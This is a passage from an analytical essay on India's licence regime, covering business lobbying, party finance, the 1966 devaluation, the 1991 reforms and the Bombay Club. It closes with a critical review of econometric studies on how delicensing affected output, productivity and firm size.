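This explains the law of 1951 better than it explains the next forty years. Industrialists accepted the principle of licensing before the foreign exchange crisis of 1956–57, when officials still approved about four in five applications. They had not agreed to the system of 1970. Venkatesan also notes that scholars disagree about how willing business was, since the alternative might have been worse.

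### How firms lobbied

The political scientist Stanley Kochanek studied Indian business lobbying for more than thirty years. His *Business and Politics in India* (University of California Press, 1974) describes a political culture often suspicious of private enterprise. Irwin quotes his later judgment that business associations had very little influence over basic economic policy. Businessmen had low status, and politicians and officials believed in state intervention and could largely ignore them. The sociologist Vivek Chibber argues nearly the opposite, that organized business kept the state too weak to make firms perform. Both could be partly right, because business may have been able to block new demands on it but not to remove old controls.

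Firms had more success with individual decisions. From the 1970s, if not earlier, large companies kept liaison officers in Delhi, whose work Bhattacharya describes in *The return of the lobbyist*. They spent much of the day in ministry corridors, finding out which desk a proposal had reached and which official was about to be transferred. Some also tracked rivals' proposals. If a compressor maker learned that the official handling its file would leave in two weeks, it could press for a signature before a successor started over. A small firm in Madras with nobody in Delhi would learn about the transfer too late.

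Trade associations did some of the same work. Bhattacharya writes that before 1991 they submitted lists of specific concessions, which often helped only a few companies. The main associations were the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry (FICCI), which represented older Indian businesses, and Assocham. According to a blogger's notes (2011) on Kochanek's *The Transformation of Interest Politics in India*, FICCI had more members but Assocham had richer ones. A third group, now called the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), rose to prominence around 1989–91. It represented younger managers, newer manufacturing industries and the south.

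Indian firms often asked officials to ban imports of goods they had begun to make. A new bearing maker, for instance, could ask them to take bearings off the Open General License list. Compressor makers would then pay more for bearings, but they might not object strongly if they were asking for the same protection for compressors. Irwin cites a 1989 World Bank report that found no official limit on how far Indian costs could exceed world prices. Without a limit, officials relied on precedent, and their decisions largely reflected lobbying for protection.

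Firms also gave money to political parties. In 1969 Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter and prime minister since 1966, persuaded Parliament to ban company donations. She presented the ban as a measure against corruption. Vaishnav and Sridharan (2015), in *The Resilience of Briefcase Politics*, think she more likely wanted to cut off money to her rivals, especially the right-wing parties that business had begun to support. The government did not replace the donations with public funding, so parties turned to undeclared cash, and politicians granted licenses in exchange for it.

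Hidden company donations favored whichever party was in office, since only the government could grant or refuse a license. Kochanek called the result "briefcase politics". Parliament made company donations legal again in 1985, but most of the money stayed hidden because a company that openly gave to one party risked punishment from another.

### Cars and scooters

Hindustan Motors, a Birla company, shows how well licensing could protect a company from competition. Its Ambassador, based on a British Morris of the 1950s, changed little for decades. Its main competitor, Premier, made an old Fiat design. In the early 1980s India produced only around 40,000 cars a year for a population of about 700 million. Customers waited years for a car, because imports were almost impossible and no new manufacturer could enter without permission. Serious competition came in December 1983, when Maruti, a government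 company partnered with Japan's Suzuki, began selling a small modern car. By the end of the decade Maruti made more than half of India's cars.

Bajaj Auto, the largest scooter maker, had the same protection but wanted to grow. In the 1970s customers waited up to ten years for one of its scooters. Rahul Bajaj, who ran the company from 1968, complained that the government would not let him expand, and said he was willing to go to jail for making too many scooters. The company first sold 100,000 vehicles in a year in 1977. At that rate, a ten-year wait implies a queue of about a million orders. Some of those orders were probably speculative, because buyers could resell their scooters for more than the list price. But much of the demand was real, since sales reached 500,000 vehicles a year by 1986, after the government had begun to relax the rules.

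A firm like Bajaj could easily lose more from licensing than it gained. Suppose it earns 500 rupees on each of 100,000 scooters while licensing keeps rivals out. In an open market, competition cuts its profit to 300 rupees a scooter, but it can sell 300,000, so its total profit rises from 50 million rupees to 90 million. Hindustan Motors could not expect a similar gain, because few people would have chosen its car if they could easily have bought a better one. Incumbents therefore disagreed about how much domestic licensing they wanted, although both companies had good reason to fear foreign competition.

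### Reliance

Business historians have thought the system favored large, established houses. gfiles, a magazine about Indian government, quotes two of them, Tripathi and Jumani, who concluded that the big houses could jump the queue because they were better informed and organized. A 1965 official report found that having a well-known foreign partner also impressed the licensing authorities. But newcomers could learn to use the rules too, and Reliance is the best-known example.

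Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of Reliance, was a yarn trader who opened a textile mill near Ahmedabad in 1966. In the 1970s, exporters of synthetic cloth could earn the right to import polyester yarn, which was scarce and expensive in India. Reliance obtained a great deal of yarn through its large cloth exports.

Such a scheme could make an unprofitable export worthwhile. Suppose a mill spends 120 rupees making cloth that it sells abroad for 100, and this entitles it to import 60 rupees' worth of yarn. If the yarn is worth 120 rupees in India, the mill loses 20 rupees on the cloth, gains 60 on the yarn and makes 40 rupees overall. To profit this way, a mill needed to understand the import rules better than its competitors and find foreign buyers quickly, but it did not need to be especially good at making cloth.

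In 1982 Reliance opened its own polyester yarn plant, for which it had obtained an industrial license. Imported yarn, which had once been the source of its profits, now competed with its own product. In the mid-1980s the *Indian Express* newspaper accused the company of getting favors from the government, which Reliance denied. The company's growth alone cannot show whether the accusation was true, because a firm could grow this way either by anticipating rule changes well or by helping to bring them about. Reliance also built large modern plants, so its success did not come only from collecting rents.

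In a 2021 draft, Jävervall and Khoban used changes in which politicians held power to estimate that political connections raised Indian firms' performance by 10 to 20 percent. In the published version, *The Impact of Trade Liberalization in the Presence of Political Distortions* (2025), they found that connections mattered much less after the government cut tariffs on inputs, because firms no longer relied as much on politicians to get materials. These estimates cover connections of all kinds, so they do not isolate the value of a license, but they fit the view that access to imports was a large part of what connected firms gained.

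### The devaluation of 1966

The first serious attempt to loosen import controls came under foreign pressure. In 1965 a World Bank mission led by the economist Bernard Bell concluded in a 14-volume report that the overvalued rupee and the controls were holding back growth. Early the next year the Bank's president told Indira Gandhi that India needed to devalue and reform if it wanted more aid. According to Irwin, the planning and finance ministers were in favor. The commerce minister, Manubhai Shah, who ran the import licenses and export subsidies, was opposed.

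The government had almost run out of foreign exchange reserves when it raised the rupee price of a dollar by 57 percent on 6 June 1966. It also ended export subsidies and cut some import duties, so the net increase was 42 percent for importers and only 22 percent for exporters.

License holders objected to the devaluation because it reduced their rents. If an imported bearing had cost 100 rupees and sold for 200 in Bombay, it now cost 142, and the rent fell from 100 rupees to 58. The All-India Importers' Association called the devaluation a "major catastrophe". But many of the critics had no licenses to protect. The left accused the government of giving in to foreign powers, and two former finance ministers predicted that the devaluation would raise prices without increasing exports.

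Shah brought back export subsidies two months later. A second drought kept foreign exchange scarce, less of the promised aid arrived than India expected, and Congress did badly in the 1967 election. Officials who had supported the devaluation lost influence. For years afterward, politicians associated devaluation with national humiliation, which made it hard to remove import controls because the overvalued rupee depended on them.

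Officials found ways to lower the rupee without formally devaluing it. In 1972 they linked it to the British pound, which was falling, and in 1975 to a group of currencies whose weights they could adjust. I. G. Patel, who later ran the central bank, wrote that they had devalued "surreptitiously" because a formal devaluation was politically impossible.

### Why Indira Gandhi tightened the controls

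Indira Gandhi eased industrial and import licensing in her first years as prime minister, but from 1969 she tightened controls again. Hankla (2006), in *Party Linkages and Economic Policy*, argues that she did so to create favors she could hand out. Under Nehru, Congress relied on local leaders who delivered blocks of votes in return for influence over policy. When Gandhi and the party's bosses split in 1969, she lost much of that organization. A party that fears losing badly at the next election has more reason to put immediate support ahead of the long-term health of the economy.

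The timing supports Hankla, and Indira Gandhi's earlier reforms make it harder to attribute the change simply to socialist beliefs. But she made those reforms when she badly needed foreign aid, so they are weak evidence of what she believed. She was also courting the left wing of Congress against the party's bosses, and new controls on big business would have helped her do that even if nobody had exchanged a license for votes or money. Hankla acknowledges that motives are hard to establish.

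### Partial reforms before the crisis

By the late 1970s, civil servants were more interested in reform than businessmen or academics were. A committee under the commerce secretary, P. C. Alexander, reported in 1978 that import licensing was too complicated. The government, which had required explicit permission for imports, then let firms import anything not on a restricted or banned list, though these lists remained long. Another committee, under Abid Hussain, proposed in 1984 that tariffs gradually replace licenses, but thought India's foreign exchange position too fragile for a quick change.

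Rajiv Gandhi became prime minister in 1984 after his mother, Indira, was assassinated, and he won a huge majority that year. He wanted a more modern and competitive economy, but when he presented his ideas to senior Congress members in 1985, they objected so strongly that he dropped them from his speech to the party. His government made smaller changes. The Open General License list, which had included 79 capital goods in 1976, had 1,170 by 1988.

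The government also raised import duties to pay for its growing deficits. The average duty, weighted by the value of imports, rose from 38 percent in 1980–81 to 87 percent in 1990. The higher duties may have weakened the defense of import licensing, although nobody seems to have intended that. If the bearing still sold for 200 rupees in Bombay but duty raised its landed cost from 138 to 187 rupees, the license holder's rent fell from 62 rupees to 13.

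Rajiv Gandhi's government had recruited several economists who had worked at the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), including Montek Singh Ahluwalia. In 1990 a new prime minister, V. P. Singh, came back from Malaysia impressed by its progress and asked Ahluwalia for a reform plan. Ahluwalia's memorandum, which The 1991 Project has published, proposed cutting budget deficits, reducing industrial licensing, and replacing import licenses with tariffs that would later fall. Senior officials discussed it for two days in June 1990, but no reforms followed. The commerce ministry wanted to keep its licensing powers, the industry ministry feared foreign competition, and the finance ministry wanted import controls for emergencies.

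### July 1991

Two months later Iraq invaded Kuwait. Oil prices soared and Indian workers in Kuwait stopped sending money home. India's reserves fell from $3.1 billion in August 1990 to $896 million in January 1991, enough for about two weeks of imports.

The government first responded as it had before, by restricting imports. From October 1990 a firm had to deposit half the value of most imports in advance, and by April 1991 it had to deposit twice their value. A compressor maker then had to deposit 200,000 rupees before it could order bearings worth 100,000. Imports other than oil fell so far that factories began to run short of materials. The government also sold gold to avoid default.

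Rajiv Gandhi was murdered during the election campaign that May. Congress won the most seats but not a majority, and chose P. V. Narasimha Rao, who had been close to retirement, as prime minister. Rao had supported Indira Gandhi's controls. He appointed Manmohan Singh, an economist and former central bank governor, as finance minister, and told him he would lose his job if his policies failed.

The central bank cut the value of the rupee on 1 July 1991 and planned a second cut for 3 July. Rao lost his nerve that morning and asked Singh to postpone it, but when Singh called the bank, the second cut had already begun. The two cuts raised the price of a dollar from 21.1 rupees to 25.6.

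Singh then ended the main export subsidy. To compensate exporters, Ahluwalia and the commerce minister, P. Chidambaram, proposed to let them earn import rights called Exim scrips, generally worth 30 percent of their exports. The ministers and Rao approved the plan the same day, though such a change would normally have taken weeks or months.

A firm that exported goods worth 1 million rupees received scrips for 300,000 rupees of imports. It could sell the scrips or use them to import goods on the restricted list. At a premium of 20 percent, selling them earned the firm 60,000 rupees. The compressor maker could now buy the right to import its bearings, and officials in Delhi did not have to decide whether it needed them. Because the import rights came from exports, imports could not suddenly use up the remaining reserves.

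On 24 July the government abolished industrial licensing for most industries. Rao had kept the industry ministry for himself, and Amar Nath Varma, his principal secretary, had worked on delicensing plans when he was that ministry's top civil servant.

### Ideas, crisis or interests

Irwin argues that the beliefs of a few economists in government explain the import reforms. Business had not demanded them, and the party that carried them out had built the system. A 2018 Brookings chapter also stresses that 1991 brought no ideological break like the elections of Margaret Thatcher or Ronald Reagan. Irwin thinks the IMF approved of the reforms but did not cause them. He also thinks the crisis alone does not explain them, because earlier crises had led to different policies.

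| Period of payments trouble | Government's main response | Import controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–58 | Refused to devalue | Much tighter |
| 1965–67 | Devalued under pressure from donors | Eased, then tightened again |
| 1973–75 | Let the rupee fall quietly | Tighter |
| 1979–81 | Borrowed from the IMF | No major reform |
| August 1990–June 1991 | Sold gold, borrowed and squeezed imports | Much tighter |
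| From July 1991 | Devalued openly | Most controls on materials and machinery removed over time |

The last two rows are the best evidence for Irwin's argument, because the same shortage of foreign exchange led to opposite policies under different ministers. Reform was also not the only option in July, since 35 left-leaning economists publicly called for tighter import controls instead.

However, the reformers had presented much the same plan in June 1990, before the crisis, without success. Manmohan Singh said it would have been difficult to make the changes without a crisis. The situation in July 1991 was also worse than in some earlier crises, because India could no longer count on aid or private loans and had already cut imports so far that production suffered. The reform probably needed both the crisis, which made the old policy very hard to continue, and the economists, who had a replacement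 ready.

The case against an IMF explanation is a little weaker than the timing of the reforms suggests. India opened negotiations for its main loan in August, after announcing the reforms, but the cabinet secretary had advised Rao to act first so that they would not look like foreign orders. The government would therefore probably have followed this order whether or not it felt pressure. India had been talking to the IMF since late 1990, and IMF staff had said that such reforms would be critical to further support. Ahluwalia's 1990 memorandum is better evidence that the plan was Indian, although he had learned some of his economics at the World Bank.

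Irwin also relies heavily on the memoirs and interviews of people who took part in the reforms. They knew what happened in the meetings, but they had reason to emphasize their own ideas. The economists Prabhat Patnaik and C. P. Chandrasekhar, by contrast, called the reforms a "silent coup" by the IMF, the World Bank and their allies in Indian government and business.

Kochanek's work gives little support to the part of that claim about business. According to the same blogger's notes (2011) on his *Liberalization and Business Lobbying in India*, he thought business had very little influence on the reforms and mostly reacted to them. But the reforms matched what business wanted fairly well. Large firms generally wanted an end to domestic licensing and easier imports of machinery and materials, and they got both. They did not want competing imports, and the ban on foreign consumer goods stayed.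 Even if business did not start the reforms, ministers could reasonably expect more trouble from reforms it disliked.

### Why the beneficiaries did not stop it

Irwin's paper begins by describing powerful vested interests behind import controls and ends by saying that producers did not really defend the old policy. Distinguishing protection from licensing makes these statements easier to reconcile. A manufacturer that wanted to keep foreign compressors out did not necessarily care whether a license, a high duty or a cheap rupee did so. In July 1991 the cheaper rupee made foreign goods more expensive, and the large tariff cuts came later. Exporters lost a subsidy but gained scrips. Importers had just endured months of severe restrictions, so even a partial reform was a relief.

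The officials who issued the licenses had more to lose. The office of the Chief Controller of Imports and Exports had a staff of 3,000 and handled about 200,000 applications a year for licenses and subsidies, about one per employee every four working days. Ashok Desai, an economist who advised the finance ministry, later wrote that angry clerks went to Chidambaram's office to kill him, found he wasn't there, and damaged the door. But the clerks had no formal power to block a minister's order. The finance ministry's two most senior economic officials were also skeptical, and Singh largely bypassed them. Varma chaired a committee every Thursday to make sure ministries carried out the reforms.

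Politicians may have had less to lose than the clerks. Desai thought that bribes for import licenses went mainly to officials and mattered little politically. Acharya and colleagues heard in the 1980s that parties were by then raising more of their money from government purchases and contracts. If so, ending licensing threatened a smaller share of party income than it would have in the early 1970s.

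The government's wide discretion also made reform easier, because ministers could change the exchange rate, import rules and many duties without a new law, just as earlier governments had tightened controls without one. When Congress members objected, Rao let them complain for three days. They were angrier about cuts to fertilizer and fuel subsidies than about trade, although around 55 specifically opposed the trade measures.

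The opposition parties could not agree to bring the government down. The left disliked the reforms but disliked the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) more, so it walked out of a confidence vote on 15 July rather than vote with the BJP. The government won by 241 to 111, with 112 abstentions. It would have won by 18 votes even if every abstainer had opposed it, so division among its opponents may have mattered less that day than in the budget votes that followed. Some of the opposition's anger was also for show. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a BJP leader, privately told Singh to ignore the attacks and carry on.

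Few voters were paying attention. In a 1996 survey, only about a fifth of the electorate had heard of the reforms.

### The Bombay Club

Organized business resistance came two years later, when the government began to cut import duties. According to *Business Standard*'s "Guarding their turf", several leading industrialists met at the Oberoi hotel in Bombay in mid-1993. The journalist Sucheta Dalal, who broke the story and named them the Bombay Club, told *Outlook India* that they wanted to stall or slow the reforms. *Business Standard* lists Rahul Bajaj among those present, but Dalal says he did not attend the first meeting.

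On 10 November 1993 eight industrialists took a note to Manmohan Singh. They said they welcomed competition but wanted a "level playing field" with foreign companies. Bhandari's *Once there was the Bombay Club* lists Bajaj and C. K. Birla among the eight. Bajaj's company had wanted freedom to expand, while Hindustan Motors, which Birla's group owned, had depended on protection, yet both men now made the same request.

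Some of their complaints were reasonable. A news agency report republished by Sikh Heritage Education describes a six-page list of demands that included lower real interest rates. If an Indian firm paid 18 percent on a loan of 100 million rupees and a multinational paid 8 percent, the Indian firm would pay 10 million rupees a year more in interest. Duties on materials could also be higher than duties on finished goods. One manufacturer, SRF, told officials that makers of nylon tire cord had "negative protection", meaning that the tariff system as a whole left them worse off than no tariffs would have. That is an argument for cutting duties on materials too, but it does not justify keeping foreign tire cord out.

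The industrialists also feared losing control of their companies, so they asked for permission to issue non-voting shares. If a family held 30 percent of a company's votes and the company raised a quarter more capital by selling ordinary shares to outsiders, the family would be left with 24 percent of the votes. If the company sold non-voting shares instead, the family would keep its 30 percent.

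FICCI strongly endorsed the Bombay Club's criticism of the reforms, while CII was more cautious, according to the notes on Kochanek. In his 1996 budget, Chidambaram, by then finance minister, announced that companies could issue non-voting shares equal to 25 percent of their issued capital. Business Standard's *The Bombay Club Syndrome Can't Be Ignored Away* reports that he justified this in the Club's terms, as a step toward a level playing field. The government also began to require a foreign company to get its Indian partner's consent before setting up on its own, though import duties kept falling. Some businessmen revived old technical agreements so that they could charge for that consent.

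## What happened to firms when industrial licenses were abolished

The Indian government abolished the industrial license requirement, a change called delicensing, for about a third of industries in 1985 and about half in 1991. Delicensing provides better evidence of how licensing affected production than the license files or the testimony about bribery, because economists can compare industries that no longer needed licenses with industries that still did.

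### Why delicensing resembles an experiment

Suppose the government stops requiring licenses for bicycle makers in 1985, and their output rises by 40 percent over the next five years. Sugar mills still need licenses, and their output rises by 30 percent over the same period. A growing economy presumably helped both industries, so the 10-point gap is a better measure of delicensing's effect than the full 40 percent, provided that the two industries would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

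Delicensing applied to an industry's firms in every state on the same day, so economists can study why the same reform had different results in different states.

The comparison would be misleading if firms had seen the reform coming, or if the government had picked industries that were about to grow anyway. The 1985 reform plausibly surprised firms, because few people had expected Rajiv Gandhi to come to power so suddenly or to be a reformer. *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008) also found no relationship between how fast an industry grew in 1980–84 and when the government abolished its licenses. But officials could have chosen industries for their prospects rather than their past growth. The 1985 list included electronic components, which a government that wanted to modernize the economy might have expected to grow with or without licensing.

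The choices in 1991 look more haphazard. The government still required licenses for 18 groups of products, including sugar, explosives, cars and refrigerators. Alfaro and Chari (2013), in *Deregulation, Misallocation, and Size*, think officials arbitrarily judged some household appliances elitist and others not.

In 1985 the government also loosened licensing for the industries it did not free. *Identifying the Aggregate Productivity Effects of Entry and Size Restrictions* (A. V. Chari, 2009; not Anusha Chari, Alfaro's coauthor) reports that the exemption limit for new investments rose from 50 million to 150 million rupees, and that the amount factories could expand without a license rose from 25 to 49 percent. Studies of the 1985 reform therefore compare industries freed from licensing with industries under looser licensing, so they probably understate the effect of ending the older system.

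Few industries remained licensed after 1991, which makes the effect of that year's reform hard to estimate. By 1997 the government had delicensed 91 percent of the industries that Aghion and colleagues studied, so those delicensed in 1991 have to be compared largely with those delicensed in 1985. If the earlier group was still growing faster because of its own delicensing, the estimated effect of the later reform would be too low.

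### More factories, but no clear rise in output

Aghion and colleagues used the government's Annual Survey of Industries, which covers registered factories, roughly those with at least ten workers, or twenty if they do not use power. Their data run from 1980 to 1997 and cover an average of 64 industries in each of 16 states that held over 95 percent of India's population. Each of the 18,324 observations is one industry in one state in one year.

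After delicensing, the number of factories in an industry rose by about 6 percent relative to industries that still needed licenses, but output rose by only about 3 percent. The output estimate was 0.032 in logarithms with a standard error of 0.042, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 5 percent to a rise of 12 percent. Delicensing may therefore have raised average output by a useful amount, but probably not by a quarter or more.

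The effect also varied widely between states. Aghion and colleagues estimated it separately for each state and found that output in delicensed industries, relative to those still licensed, rose in nine states and fell in seven. Eleven of these 16 estimates were statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### How state labor law changed the result

Aghion and colleagues thought labor law might explain why some states did better. The Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 governs disputes between employers and workers throughout India, but states can amend it. Following earlier work by the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, they gave a state +1 for each year in which its amendments favored workers on balance and −1 for each year in which its amendments favored employers, then added up the scores over time. West Bengal, the most pro-worker state, went from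 +2 to +4 between 1980 and 1997. Andhra Pradesh, the most pro-employer, scored between −2 and −3. Six states stayed at zero throughout.

Their main regression was

*y* = *θ*(*d* × *r*) + *A* + *B* + *C* + *u*

Here *y* is the logarithm of an industry's output in a given state and year. The variable *d* is 0 while the industry needs licenses and 1 once it does not, and *r* is the state's labor law score. *A* is a constant for each industry in each state, which allows for lasting advantages such as West Bengal's nearness to coal. *B* allows for anything that happened to an industry nationwide in a given year, and *C* for anything that happened to a whole state. The last term, *u*, is whatever remains unexplained.

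The coefficient *θ* measures how an industry's growth after delicensing varied with each point on the labor law score. The estimate was −0.054, with a standard error of 0.024, so each point toward workers reduced a delicensed industry's output by about 5 percent relative to the same industry in other states. For West Bengal, which scored four points toward workers, the total effect was −0.216, or about 19 percent less output.

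Aghion and colleagues also estimated what each state would have produced in 1997 if labor law had made no difference to the effects of delicensing. Actual output was about 10 percent above this estimate in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, 9 percent below it in Maharashtra, and 18 percent below it in West Bengal.

These figures show how production was distributed among states but not how much delicensing changed India's total, because *B* absorbs any effect of delicensing on an industry that was common to all states. If delicensing had raised output by 25 percent in a state with a neutral score, it would still have raised West Bengal's output slightly. Since the average effect seems to have been much smaller, output in West Bengal's delicensed industries probably fell relative to output in its licensed ones.

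Aghion and colleagues attribute this to competition between states. Suppose a compressor maker in Madras and another in Calcutta both want to expand once they no longer need licenses. The Madras firm, in pro-employer Tamil Nadu, finds it easier to hire because it expects less trouble if it later has to reorganize. It expands more, the price of compressors falls, and the Calcutta firm loses customers. Under licensing, the Calcutta firm's market share was safer because neither firm could grow much without permission.

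### How far to trust the labor law result

The result remained statistically significant when Aghion and colleagues left out any one state, and hardly changed when they allowed tariff cuts and easier foreign investment to have different effects under different labor laws. The second check matters because these reforms came together in 1991. Aghion and colleagues also ran 100 trials in which they gave each industry a random delicensing date. In 7 of them, the false dates produced a statistically stronger result than the true ones. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the real dates mattered.

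When Aghion and colleagues controlled for all fixed differences in how states responded to delicensing as a check, the coefficient went from −0.054 to −0.202. This estimate relies only on the few states that amended their labor laws between 1980 and 1997. The direction of the result therefore seems more reliable than its size.

The most serious criticism concerns the labor law score. *Big Reforms but Small Payoffs* (Gupta, Hasan and Kumar 2009) summarizes the objections of the economist Aditya Bhattacharjea. It is often hard to say objectively whether an amendment favors workers or employers. Courts may interpret an amendment in ways its wording does not suggest, and if most firms ignore the law, its wording hardly matters. The score also gives minor procedural changes the same weight as major ones. It rates Kerala, a state known for strong unions and Communist-led governments, as pro-employer.

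Enforcement matters especially for layoffs. Since 1982, a national amendment has required firms with at least 100 workers to get state permission before laying any of them off. Two states with identical laws could handle these requests very differently, and the score would not reflect the difference.

Random errors in the score would tend to make labor law look less important than it was. Errors would be more harmful if the score tracked something else, such as how state officials treated business in general. Aghion and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for how long each party had governed each state, and the result held.

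Gupta and colleagues classified each state's labor law by majority vote among several codings, including one by Bhattacharjea. They reasoned that if labor law was the cause, it should do the most harm to industries that need many workers per machine. Using data on 42 industries in 15 states from 1980 to 2004, they found that labor-intensive industries grew more slowly after delicensing in states with inflexible labor law. But manufacturing as a whole grew about equally fast in states with different labor laws. These results support Aghion and colleagues' view that labor law was the cause, but suggest that its effect was concentrated in labor-intensive industries.

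### Productivity after the 1985 reform

The two studies of labor law mostly measured how much factories produced. Licensing might also have made Indian industry less efficient by keeping labor and machinery in the wrong factories. Suppose two compressor factories have 100 workers each. One makes four compressors a year per worker and the other makes two, for a total of 600. If 50 workers move from the less productive factory to the more productive one, the total rises to 700, even though output per worker stays the same at each factory.

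Chari estimated gains of this kind from the 1985 reform, using factory records from four years between 1982–83 and 1990–91. Ending the data there excludes most of the effects of the other reforms of 1991. The records cover 211 narrowly defined industries, and the government had freed 41 of them from licensing. In 1983 those 41 accounted for about 16 percent of factory employment and 24 percent of output.

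Between 1985 and 1988, output in the freed industries rose by about 32 percent relative to the others, while the number of factories showed almost no relative change. Between 1988 and 1991, the number of factories rose by about 36 percent relative to the others. This order makes sense because an existing factory can add a shift or a machine fairly quickly, while a newcomer has to find land, raise money and build. But output in the freed industries had already grown about 13 percent faster between 1983 and 1985, before the reform. That difference was not quite statistically significant but is large enough to suggest that some of the later growth might have happened without the reform.

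Chari used a model to estimate productivity from the timing. In the model, licensing imposes an entry cost, *f*, and a burden on expansion, *e*, that grows with a firm's output. The least efficient firm that survives has unit cost *c*. Average factory size is proportional to *c*/*e*, and the industry becomes more productive as *c* falls.

Between 1985 and 1988, average factory size in the freed industries rose by 0.22 log points relative to the others, after adjusting for factories that closed. Chari treats this as a 22 percent fall in *e*, since few new factories had opened yet. By 1991, new factories had brought average size back to about where it started. If *c*/*e* ended up unchanged while *e* fell by 22 percent, *c* must also have fallen by 22 percent, which is how Chari arrives at the estimate that productivity rose by about 22 percent.

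The model can also divide the gain between entry and expansion. It implies that *c* raised to the power *k* + 2 is proportional to *e* × *f*, where *k* describes how much costs vary between firms and is about 2.2 here. In logarithms, the combined fall in *e* and *f* is therefore 4.2 × 0.22, or 0.92. Taking away the 0.22 for *e* leaves 0.70 for *f*, which means the cost of entry fell by about half. On these figures, easier expansion accounts for a quarter of the productivity gain and easier entry for three-quarters. (The draft's abstract has the two shares the wrong way round.)

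The 22 percent is much less certain than it looks because it assumes that average factory size returned exactly to its starting point. Chari's estimate of the overall change in size was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.13, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.28. In this model, the productivity gain equals 0.22 minus that change, so even if the 0.22 is exactly right, the gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to over 40 percent.

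Chari also looked for direct evidence that workers had moved to more productive factories, by measuring how closely a factory's share of employment followed its output per worker. In the freed industries this measure rose from 0.34 in 1985 to 1.02 in 1988, while in the others it rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. We would expect this if the most productive factories could now expand. But the same calculation implies that output per worker in the freed industries more than doubled in three years, which is hard to believe.

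Chari's figures for the comparison industries also look odd. The number of factories falls by about a quarter between 1985 and 1988, but in Aghion and colleagues' data, which come from the same survey, the number in a typical industry rises between 1985 and 1990. Chari's factory records may contain errors that Aghion and colleagues avoided by following only industries with data for every year.

Why ending licenses would have brought in so many new factories is also unclear. In 1983 the average factory in the delicensed industries had fixed capital of about 1.4 million rupees. Since 1982, new investments below 50 million rupees had generally needed no license, so most newcomers of ordinary size could already have entered. Delicensing may have helped them indirectly, for example by letting the large factories that bought their parts expand. But Chari's model assumes that every entrant pays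 for a license, so it probably overstates the effect of ending entry licensing.

Productivity can also rise because firms improve, which Chari's model leaves out. Sivadasan (2011), in *Barriers to Competition and Productivity*, studied the industries that the government opened to foreign investment from 1991 and those it opened to cheaper imports. Productivity rose significantly in both groups, mostly because existing plants improved rather than because production moved to better ones. This gives reason to expect that some Indian managers also responded to new domestic rivals by running their factories better, though the study was not about delicensing.

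### Large firms grew, and the middle shrank

Chari's data did not identify the same factory from one year to the next. Alfaro and Chari could follow individual firms from 1989 to 2005 using Prowess, a database of company accounts. It covers companies that produce over 70 percent of India's industrial output, but leaves out businesses that do not file accounts.

The first comparison covers firms that already existed before the 1991 reform and follows them to 1995. Sales in the industries freed from licensing were 11 to 15 percent lower than if these firms had kept pace with firms in licensed industries. Since the economy was growing, established firms in the freed industries probably grew more slowly rather than shrank.

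The effects of delicensing varied with firm size. Alfaro and Chari used quantile regression, which estimates the effect at different points in the ranking of firms from smallest to largest. In delicensed industries, sales were about 8 percent lower at the median but about 17 percent higher at the 95th percentile. The largest established firms had been under capacity limits for decades, so it makes sense that they grew once the limits ended.

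Sales were also about 19 percent higher at the 5th percentile. Alfaro and Chari see this as a sign that small firms entered, but that seems wrong, because an influx of small firms would pull the 5th percentile down. Better evidence for small entrants comes from the accounts, which show thousands of new companies after 1991, most of them much smaller than the established ones.

Delicensing did not clearly make industries less concentrated. Alfaro and Chari measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, which equals 1 for a monopoly. Between 1989–90 and 2003–05, the index fell from 0.28 to 0.21 in delicensed industries, but it also fell from 0.37 to 0.27 in industries that still needed licenses, so something else, perhaps imports or general growth, was probably reducing concentration in both groups. In their regression, the extra decline in delicensed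 industries was small and not statistically significant.

Alfaro and Chari then estimated how much India gained each year from labor and capital moving to more productive firms. From 1991 to 2005, the gain averaged 1.4 percent a year in freed industries and 1.3 percent in restricted ones. Over 14 years, the difference adds up to less than 2 percent of output, a much weaker result than Chari's for 1985. The freed industries gained nearly 3 percent a year up to 1995, but only 0.5 percent in the next five years. The estimates also depend on the strong assumption that Indian firms would have had the same spread of productivity as American ones if nothing had distorted their decisions.

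### Why estimates of misallocation do not isolate licensing

The best-known estimate of how badly India uses its labor and capital is much larger. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 40 to 60 percent if India allocated labor and capital among its factories as well as the United States did, compared with 30 to 50 percent for China.

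Their method compares what different factories earn from the same inputs. Suppose one compressor factory earns 150 rupees from each 100 rupees' worth of labor and machinery, and another earns 110. The first should expand, and as it sells more compressors its price will fall until the two earn the same. If the gap persists, something must be holding the first factory back or propping up the second. In a simple version of their model, the loss is

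log(actual productivity) = log(best possible productivity) − (*σ*/2) × *V*

where *V* is the variance of the logarithm of these earnings across factories and *σ* measures how readily customers switch between factories' products. If *σ* is 3 and *V* is 0.2, the loss is 0.3 in logarithms, so the industry makes about 26 percent less than it could with the same inputs.

Licensing could create such gaps by stopping a good factory from growing. Hsieh and Klenow found that larger Indian plants tended to earn more relative to their inputs, which fits a system that held back big firms. But many other things would produce the same gaps. In a lecture, Klenow (2022) listed taxes that differ between firms, restrictions on firing workers, market power, state-owned banks and favoritism, along with licensing and limits on land use. The method measures differences in what factories earn from their inputs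 but does not identify which of these causes is responsible.

Rotemberg and White (2017) point out that bad records also look like misallocation. If a clerk records a factory's machinery as worth 1 million rupees instead of 10 million, the factory appears to earn a lot from very little capital, so by this method it should have more. Hsieh and Klenow reduced this problem by comparing India with the United States, where records also contain errors, but this works only if Indian records are no worse.

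Only the part of Chari's 22 percent estimate that comes from limits on expansion, about 5 percent, is at all comparable to Hsieh and Klenow's 40 to 60 percent. Hsieh and Klenow assumed that the number of firms was fixed, so their figure leaves out the losses from keeping newcomers from starting. That 5 percent applies to industries that made about a quarter of India's factory output, and Hsieh and Klenow's data begin in 1987, after the government had freed those industries from licensing. The two figures therefore don't show that licensing caused about half of India's problem.

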